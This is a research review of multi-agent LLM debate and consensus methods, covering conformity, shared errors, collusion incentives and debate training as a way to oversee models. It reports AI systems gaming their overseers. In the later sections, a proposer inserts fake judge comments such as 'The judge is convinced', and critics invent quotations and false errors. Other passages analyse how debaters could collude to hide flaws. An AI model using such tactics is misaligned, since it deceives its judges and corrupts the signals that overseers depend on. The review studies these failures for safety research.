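Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared two families of methods on 13 datasets with nine models. What they call collaborative debate is consensus-seeking discussion among three models. In the adversarial method, one model has to act as a devil's advocate against another. Average accuracy on the seven text-only datasets was as follows, in percent:

| Model | Direct answer | Majority of five answers | Consensus-seeking | Devil's advocate |
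|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Compulsory opposition did worse than a direct answer for all five models. Discussion did better, but it was at most 1.3 points better than a majority vote and was worse once. Li and colleagues argue that stronger models are harmed less by opposition. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-4o-mini had the highest direct accuracy but lost 6.1 points, while Qwen2.5-14B lost only 1.7.

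Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, where two copies of Qwen 2.5 debated questions about a story that the judge, a third copy, could not read. They started with 35 prompts describing debating strategies. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the worst half and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the prompts that won the most debates, while the other kept pairs of prompts that together led the judge to the right answer. Both versions used the same debate rules.

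On new questions, prompts selected for winning often led to verdicts at least as accurate as those from prompts selected for helping, even though selecting for wins doesn't require anybody to know the right answers. Reedi and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap between accuracy on the training questions and on new ones, which was up to 13.9 percentage points smaller for prompts selected for winning. But that figure comes from the smallest experiment, which had three training questions and three test questions. With 100 of each, selecting for winning did better by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but worse by 1.6 for the model in between.

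Selecting prompts for winning also favoured dishonest strategies. In one run with 100 questions, prompts based on logic and evidence led for most of the experiment, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The researchers advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) found that groups without a judge did worst when every model was told to be highly agreeable, and best when some were told to be agreeable and others independent.

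Changing the tone of a debate may also change what models write more than what they conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave newer models, including members of the GPT-5.6 family, friendly, neutral or hostile instructions while they discussed 50 questions about political and social opinions. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their final choice matched their first one in more than 92% of comparisons. These questions have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show which tone is better. But it suggests that the debaters' tone could easily mislead a judge who treats it as a sign of how strongly they disagree.

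### How both sets of results can be true

Zero-sum debate helped most in experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so even debaters whose only goal was to win could gain by quoting it. Chen and colleagues gave their judges the whole task, so the debaters had less to add but could still confuse the judges. The strongest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested also did worse with a debate than alone when nothing was hidden from it. The result from Reedi and colleagues fits this pattern, since their judge could not read the story.

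Most of the positive results without a hidden text came from Elasky and colleagues, whose critic was free to agree. Those gains and the losses in Chen and colleagues' zero-sum debates both suggest that models should not have to attack an answer they believe is right.

None of these comparisons tested the situation that zero-sum debate was designed for, in which a model has its own reason to mislead the judge. The debaters had no such reason until a prompt told them to win, so telling them to cooperate removed it. A model with its own reason could follow every instruction in the collaborative prompt and still mislead the judge by quoting selectively, admitting a trivial weakness and stating a confidence of 0.95. An opponent with a reason to expose it might then be worth the extra noise. Testing this would require giving one debater a hidden goal and comparing both sets of rules with a judge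 weaker than either debater.

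## Premature consensus and collusion

Models can agree on a wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose two models both call 1,001 prime. Each may have made the same mistake before reading the other's answer (shared error). One may have found that 7 divides 1,001 but changed its answer when the other disagreed (conformity). Or both may have found the factor and left it out because each gains if the judge accepts "prime" (collusion).

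The final text could be the same in every case, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else:

| Cause | Answers before any discussion | What should break the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Both wrong in the same way | Adding a model that does not make the mistake |
| Conformity | At least one right | Hiding the other model's answer |
| Collusion | Right or wrong | Rewarding one model for exposing the error |

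Most studies record the models' first answers, so they can distinguish errors the models shared from the start from errors they adopted by conforming. Hardly any vary the rewards, which a test for collusion would require.

### Giving up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three. The models answered questions from three benchmarks, read one another's reasoning for two rounds, and voted. Discussion made the vote less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on MMLU, for a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. The largest rise, from 57.8% to 63.4%, was also on MMLU, for a group with one of each model. Many of the other changes were within the margin of error.

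Models in these groups changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model had given it.

But models also change their answers when they aren't shown any disagreement. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took 1,040 questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. They asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' answers, and the copies changed 1,923 of their 5,200 answers (37%).

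That left 3,277 answers that were stable under reconsideration. When the copies saw one another's answers, without the reasoning, they dropped 960 of these for an answer another copy had given:

- 295 changes were from right to wrong
- 349 were from wrong to right
- 316 were from one wrong answer to another.

The copies gave up about 20% of the 1,466 stable answers that were right. Of the 1,811 that were wrong, only 920 belonged to a copy that could see a right answer, and it adopted that answer in about 38% of those cases. When Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many copies backed each answer, the gap narrowed to 24% for right answers given up and 33% for right answers adopted. Conformity therefore did more good than harm to individual answers in this experiment.

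Reading the others' full reasoning made the group's majority vote no more accurate than reconsidering alone did. It corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

Pressure from a unanimous group is stronger. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer alone, then used scripted replies to tell them that four other models all agreed on a different answer. When the scripted answer was wrong, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts.

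Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, particularly on GPQA, so Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer. Faced with four wrong peers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. They abandoned correct answers most often on the kinds of question they could not check themselves.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of models with groups of people and found that the models' choices followed those of their peers more closely, though people conform too.

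### Why discussion may leave average accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why good and bad changes tend to cancel out. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a model's belief in the right answer is a martingale during discussion, which means its expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

They represent each language model's beliefs as an urn of coloured balls. If the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, the model's belief in the right answer is 60%. To answer, the model draws a ball at random and puts it back. When it reads another model's answer, it adds a ball for that answer.

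If the other model has the same belief, there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.6 it gives the right answer. The urn then has four right balls out of six, and the belief rises to 66.7%.
- With probability 0.4 it gives the wrong answer. The urn then has three right balls out of six, and the belief falls to 50%.

The average is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, the same as at the start. The theorem assumes that a model and the peers it reads have the same average belief. A model that reads better-informed peers will improve on average, but those peers will get worse if they give its answers the same weight.

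If five models each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. Discussion before the vote can reduce this gain by making the models' mistakes more alike. If all five always gave the same answer after discussion, and each was still right 60% of the time, the vote would also be right 60% of the time.

The benchmark results show a similar pattern. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent, for groups of five copies:

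| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| One agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Merging, in the last row, is the closest to a synthesis, and it does worse than asking one model. For Qwen, nearly all of the gap between merging and voting comes from arithmetic (43% against 99%) and school-level maths problems (73% against 94%). Merging scored slightly higher than voting on professional medicine questions, so the result doesn't show that merging is always worse.

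These results fit earlier work. Hao and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2024 study by Smit and colleagues, that found no consistent advantage for multi-agent debate over a single model.

But the theorem assumes that each answer adds one ball regardless of the argument behind it, which leaves out the main reason for having a discussion. A model that reads "7 × 143 = 1,001" should stop believing that 1,001 is prime, however many others say it is. To test what would happen if discussion favoured the truth, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in any right answer that a model gave. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, but claims that models can check might have part of the same effect.

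### Telling models to agree less

Prompting models to be more independent, an obvious remedy for conformity, made only a modest difference when Yao and colleagues tested it. They wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker", and tried them in every combination. On commonsense questions, two copies of Qwen3-32B scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and a pair of Qwen and Llama 3.3-70B scored between 79.0% and 82.1%. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, but the Qwen and Llama pair did best when both models were troublemakers, so there is little support for any particular mixture.

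Prompting models to be independent can also make them less likely to accept correct answers from other models. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that demanded an immediate answer and found that whenever a prompt clearly improved models' resistance to wrong peers, it also made them less likely to accept right ones. On MMLU, the strongest published prompt raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected by 15.3 points. Hao and colleagues urged independence on the models most likely to follow their peers, which reduced both harmful and helpful changes and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

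Wynn and colleagues told models that they would receive a payoff only for right answers. This didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers the models abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. But the payoff existed only in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test real incentives.

Having models work through the question before answering was more successful. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models that did this kept right answers more often (by 7.2 points) and accepted right corrections more often (by 9.6 points) in MMLU subjects where they could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It made no significant difference in subjects that depend on recall. Unlike an instruction to stand firm, a derivation gives the model its own evidence.

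This supports collecting each model's answer and reasoning before it sees any other model's. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested a stricter version in which ten copies of a model revised their own answers without seeing the others'. On difficult arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.0% agreement and 61.0% accuracy this way. When the copies read one another's solutions, agreement rose to 83.5% but accuracy fell to 58.8%. Copies that read solutions to unrelated problems were the most accurate, at 63.2%, so the relevant solutions gave no measurable benefit.

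Across three small models and two benchmarks, discussion never significantly beat separate revision, and it used two to three times as many tokens. Larger models might make better use of the discussion. Saving the separate first answers also gives a later reader a way to detect conformity.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Separate answers don't protect against a mistake that all the models make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake, using two large sets of existing benchmark results. In one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

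Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met might also choose the same one. The numbers therefore do not show how much of the overlap comes from similar training. But whatever its cause, the overlap makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across more than 100 open-weight models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

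By a standard formula, N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only about 2.6 independent ones. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem.

Using different models helps more, but how much depends on the models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two estimates of the same quantity correlated at about 0.9 when both came from one model and 0.6 when they came from two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. Errors by leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different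 Gemini models. Six leading judges, with an average correlation of 0.44, provided less evidence than two independent judges would.

The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07. Weaker judges therefore add more independent evidence, but they are wrong more often, and the most independent panel did not always have the most accurate vote. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

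*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong, more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Voting could not have produced the right answers to those questions. A synthesis could in principle, because it can contain an answer that none of the models first gave, but only if one of them noticed the shared mistake.

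### When both models gain from a false answer

Whether two models collude depends on how they are rewarded. Suppose the true answer to a question is hard to explain, so the judge accepts it only 60% of the time. The judge accepts a simpler false answer 90% of the time if neither model points out its flaw, and 20% of the time if one does. The table compares the rewards under Kenton and colleagues' scheme, where the critic receives 1 − r when the proposer receives r, with those under an arrangement that rewards both models when the judge accepts their joint text.

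| What the models do | Chance of acceptance | Zero-sum debate: proposer, critic | Joint text: each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 60% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Give the false answer and expose its flaw | 20% | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Give the false answer and hide its flaw | 90% | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the zero-sum debate, a critic that hides the flaw scores 0.7 less than one that exposes it. The proposer can therefore expect to be exposed, so it does better with the true answer, which earns 0.6 instead of 0.2. The two scores always add up to 1, so no deal can benefit both models. With the joint text, each model gains 0.3 by agreeing on the falsehood, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

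Models have an incentive to collude when they share a reward that a false answer can earn more easily than a true one. A shared aim alone does not create this incentive. In the theory of *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, both debaters also have the same aim, but the payoff rewards information about the right answer rather than acceptance by the judge. A judge that reliably preferred the true answer would remove the incentive in the example, but people need these methods because they do not have such a judge.

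### When a fixed total is not enough

A debate can lose its zero-sum protection in several ways, some of them easy to overlook.

The simplest case is a badly designed draw. If each side receives 0.5 for a draw, the total is still 1. If each receives 0.6, two evenly matched debaters both do better by agreeing to a draw than by competing, which would give each an expected 0.5. A bonus for both sides, perhaps for keeping the debate short, can have a similar effect if it is larger than what the critic gives up by staying silent. In the table, a bonus of 0.2 would not be enough to keep the critic silent, but it would be if exposing the flaw raised the critic's payoff by only 0.15.

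Two debaters cannot both gain by colluding across many debates if their payoffs simply add up. Suppose they swap roles and each lets the other's false answer pass. Each can expect 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 win over the two debates, the same as the 0.6 + 0.4 from true answers. But suppose the developer keeps every model that wins at least one of its two debates. With true answers, each has a 76% chance of being kept (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). If they hide each other's flaws, the chance rises to 91% (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), so both gain.

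Debaters may also have aims outside the game, like the proposer with a hidden second aim that Holland and colleagues studied. Suppose the critic gains V, for some outside reason, if the false answer is accepted. The critic can expect 0.1 + 0.9V if it hides the flaw and 0.8 + 0.2V if it exposes the flaw. Hiding the flaw is better whenever V is greater than 1, the most the critic can win in the debate.

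The threshold could be much lower if the debaters are copies of one model, as they are in Kenton and colleagues' study. If the model acted to maximize its copies' combined payoff, that total would be 1 whatever the verdict, so even a slight preference for the false answer could decide its behavior. Rewarding each role separately in training is meant to produce debaters that pursue their own side's payoff, but it cannot guarantee this.

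### Would advanced systems collude?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asked what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligent system. The argument, as restated in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, starts from how hard it is for several actors to collude successfully. Drexler concludes that people can readily prevent collusion among systems that only answer questions, and can therefore use very capable systems to work on AI safety.

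Adding critics can make collusion harder because a single honest critic may be enough to expose a falsehood. If ten critics each have an 80% chance of going along with the falsehood and decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about 11%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 80%. Using similar models therefore increases the risk of collusion as well as of shared error.

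The argument is less reassuring about ordinary debate, which has only two players. Some people who find Drexler convincing about large and carefully designed groups still expect two unconstrained debaters to collude once they are capable enough. General arguments about intelligent agents can't settle whether systems will collude, because that depends on the systems' goals and what they can gain.

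There appears to be no documented case of collusion in a synthesis protocol. This is weak evidence of safety, because most of the experiments used prompts without real payoffs, so the models had nothing to gain from a shared falsehood. In a study that only measures accuracy, collusion would also look like an ordinary wrong answer.

### A separate judge

If a judge makes the final decision, debaters can't settle a question merely by giving way. Yao and colleagues compared groups with and without a judge on MMLU Pro. With a judge, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 71.1% for two copies of Qwen and from 65.8% to 72.3% for Qwen paired with Llama. For three copies of Qwen, it rose only from 72.1% to 72.8%. The larger gains for pairs may come partly from breaking ties, because two models that still disagree have no majority. Telling the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference.

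However, a judge can share the debaters' errors. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers to grade other models and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When the judge and the model it was grading had chosen the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. These results suggest choosing a judge whose mistakes differ from the debaters', but the company that made a judge is a poor guide to whether its mistakes will differ.

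A separate judge also does not prevent collusion if both debaters are rewarded for its approval. The judge then reads one agreed argument and no rebuttal, as it would in consultancy. At least one participant needs a reason to object.

### Keeping objections beside the synthesis

A synthesis could come with a list of the objections it did not resolve. In the example of 1,001, the answer "probably prime" would appear next to the unanswered claim that 7 × 143 = 1,001, so a reader could check the multiplication and reject the answer.

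Nobody seems to have tested such a list directly against a synthesis alone, but several results suggest that discussions lose useful dissent. In one of Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, ten copies of Ministral-3-8B answered arithmetic problems. For 53.0% of the problems, at least one copy had the right answer, but the group's vote was right on only 20.7%. The gaps on multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence, because ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) also reports a benefit from letting models see disagreement.

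A single correct dissenter helps, though not always by much. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models gave up right answers on MMLU 22.8% of the time when the group was unanimously wrong, and 15.3% of the time when one member gave the right answer. A devil's advocate who offered a second wrong answer made no clear difference. Hao and colleagues varied how many of four peers gave the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6% when none did, 14.0% when one did and 61.2% when two did.

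These dissenters mostly gave an answer without an argument, and a factorization would probably have been more convincing. But a list of objections can lead a reader who cannot check them to doubt a sound conclusion. Listing only objections that contain a checkable claim would reduce this risk, though it would also leave out some true objections that are hard to verify.

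## Training models with debate or consensus as the reward

A prompted debater finds weaknesses in the judge only by chance, but training makes the search for them systematic because it reinforces any argument that scores well, including false ones.

A judge's accuracy on prompted debates is a poor guide to how well it will work as a source of rewards, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. This is called reward hacking. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong solutions but nearly always accepts those that contain a certain confident phrase. If only one wrong solution in 100 contains the phrase, this flaw barely affects the judge's measured accuracy. But wrong solutions with the phrase are rewarded more often during training than those without it, so the phrase spreads until most wrong solutions contain it. The judge then accepts most of the wrong solutions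 it sees, even though it hasn't changed.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K with a judge model's verdicts as the reward. The share of solutions that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of all solutions were wrong but accepted. Zhou argues that a judge who reads a proposed answer rates how plausible it looks. Debate training is meant to counter this by adding a critic.

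### The first successful training run

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant gain. In the 2024 study, Llama 3 8B debated questions about a story that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. It then wrote alternative speeches for the same side of a question, and training favoured the speeches that left the judge more confident in that side. This second stage did not use the correct answers.

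Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers without reading each other's speeches. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttals. But the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

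This training could only make the debates more useful to the judge. It could not teach the model to answer questions better, because one debater always had to defend a wrong answer.

### Debate before a judge that stays the same

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test so far of whether debate training improves a model's own answers. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below this but soon overtook it.

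The same model played both proposer and critic, with payoffs of *r* and 1 − *r*. After training, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first answer. They used the true answers to measure the results but not to train the debaters. For comparison, they trained a proposer without a critic, and another whose reward came from the true answers. The table shows the highest accuracy each reached on problems outside the training set.

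| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with true answers raised the peak by 4.67 percentage points (calculated from unrounded figures), and adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the points lost by relying on the judge.

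The 45% is a rough estimate because the gap is small and the top figure comes from a single training run. If the top figure were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two stayed the same, the share would be 66%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they overstate their statistical confidence by treating several attempts at one problem as independent.

Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, even though the reward kept rising, while with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because people who have no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and need a method that still works if they train too long. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on the proposer, but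 it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward could mean that the solutions are better or that the judge is easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. It is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. The formula is

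MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects.

For example, suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones. Later, it accepts 68 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones:

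| | Solutions accepted | Right verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 69 | 87 | 0.69 |
| Late | 92 | 74 | 0.29 |

The reward has risen by a third although the solutions are no better. The judge's accuracy is still 74%, but accepting everything would score 70%. The fall in MCC shows more clearly that the verdicts have lost most of their information.

In the real experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

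### Impersonating the judge

The unopposed proposer learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. One such comment, made with a weakened judge, was "The judge is convinced". These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

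One trick could spread this far because it worked on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems. Gains in reward from the judge carried over to new problems more easily. Mathematical skill is partly specific to each problem, but a phrase that earns undeserved reward from the judge on one problem will probably earn it on the next.

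The proposer did not pick up the same habits in debate, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy without preventing the later decline.

### What the critics learned

The critic also hacked the judge, which favoured long arguments. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these early runs. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess, though these limits may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

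The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection. In the successful runs, critics correctly pointed out missing steps, but they also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. At the 150-word limit, critics used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held up.

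Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. A program could catch the invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, as in the experiments where debaters quoted a hidden story. False claims about a problem's meaning would be harder to catch.

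Allowing the proposer a rebuttal raised accuracy under the weakened judge to nearly that of an ordinary debate under the standard judge. It brought no benefit with the standard judge, which already performed adequately without it. The rebuttals were often accusations in capital letters.

In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse. The same was true of debates whose critic did not learn. These results show that adding a critic is not enough by itself, but they are not evidence of collusion.

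Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from critics, comparing the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Because nobody uses the critic's output after training, a lie does no harm if the proposer still learns to answer correctly. This argument is weaker if lies lead the judge to penalise good solutions often enough.

### When the payoff contradicts the prompt

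The honest-broker prompt, which told the critic to confirm correct solutions, had little lasting effect. The critic often followed it early in training, but by late training it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack.

Over many problems, the critic learns to quibble because quibbling increases its reward. Suppose a solution is correct, and seven of the judge's eight votes accept it when the critic confirms it. The critic gets a reward of 1/8. If a quibble about the wording changes two of those votes, the critic gets 3/8. The solution still wins the majority, but the critic has tripled its reward by ignoring the instruction.

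The same would probably happen to cooperative prompts. In the direct comparisons by Yongqiang Chen and colleagues, the collaborative prompt asked debaters to concede points and admit weaknesses. Under payoffs of *r* and 1 − *r*, any admission that loses votes also lowers the debater's reward, so training would tend to remove such admissions or make them trivial. The comparisons tested models before this kind of training, and their results may not hold after it. A developer who wants debaters to cooperate after training has to reward cooperation as well as ask for it.

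Kenton and colleagues tried something close to this. They froze the proposer and rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly. Yet the same model learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when they rewarded it for that instead. As a critic, it struggled to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. This scheme also needs the true answers, which are missing in the cases that debate is meant for.

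The reward could also override bad instructions, but only where the judge could detect the bad behavior. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. But when they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge accepted these false claims, so the reward did not discourage them.

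Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these tests were mild. A bad aim a model acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove than one from a prompt.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Another group ran a similar experiment at about the same time with Qwen3-30B as the debater. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team attributes the difference in results partly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and the other group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, possibly to leave room for improvement.

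The two trends are compatible. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to sound alarming, the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still 35 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so the proposer is still rewarded more often for being right. The proposer learns from this difference, and would have nothing to learn from if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything.

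### Does the critic need training?

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection to approximate training without changing any model. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker judge scored the results. They then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it drew ten solutions at random and kept the one that scored best with the judge. They could similarly strengthen the critic by keeping the most damaging of several critiques.

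On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On both tasks, the critic and rebuttal rounds worked better than giving the proposer a similar amount of additional thinking. On formal mathematical proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate, and rebuttals made results worse.

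Strengthening the critic made no detectable difference on any task. If that holds in real training, most of the benefit comes from having criticism at all, and the competition that gives zero-sum debate its theoretical guarantees adds little.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, critics that did not learn brought no gain. The two results may differ because best-of-N selection optimizes against the judge much less strongly than training does. When the proposer draws ten solutions from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite comes up only 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Under best-of-N, the proposer also cannot learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, which is how the unopposed Gemini model came to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns how to get past it. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point about its own result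 and notes that its small sample could have hidden a modest benefit. Its debaters also worked without private reasoning, and its judge answered with a single token.

### Rewarding agreement

A developer can also reward models for agreeing with each other, without using a judge. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with a method called multi-agent consensus alignment, described in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of a small model discuss a question over two rounds, and the majority answer is used as the label. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to the majority answer. In the most successful versions, it also makes the model less likely to produce reasoning that led to other answers.

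Accuracy rose for all four models. Llama 8B's group accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, went from 32.8% to 59.7% with the best version. With one training algorithm, consensus labels did nearly as well as true ones on MATH (44.8% against 48.6%) and slightly better on GSM8K (84.2% against 83.2%).

Some of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the 256-token limit and in a readable format, rather than from better reasoning. On GPQA, the smallest model rose from 0.5% to 16.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers also found improvements without the token limit.

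Agreement also rose more than accuracy. The same model's three copies were unanimous on 13.4% of GSM8K questions before training and 43.4% after. Their group accuracy rose by at most 13.5 points, from 49.6% to 63.1%. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify a model's existing biases and that it needs a model good enough to produce a meaningful consensus.

### When the majority is wrong

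Suppose a model is asked 16 times whether 1,001 is prime. Ten answers say it is, and six correctly give 7 as a factor. If the majority answer is used as the label, the ten wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the six right ones get 0. Training then makes "prime" more common, so the next majority is larger. The reward measures whether an answer matches the model's usual answer, so it tracks correctness only on questions the model usually gets right.

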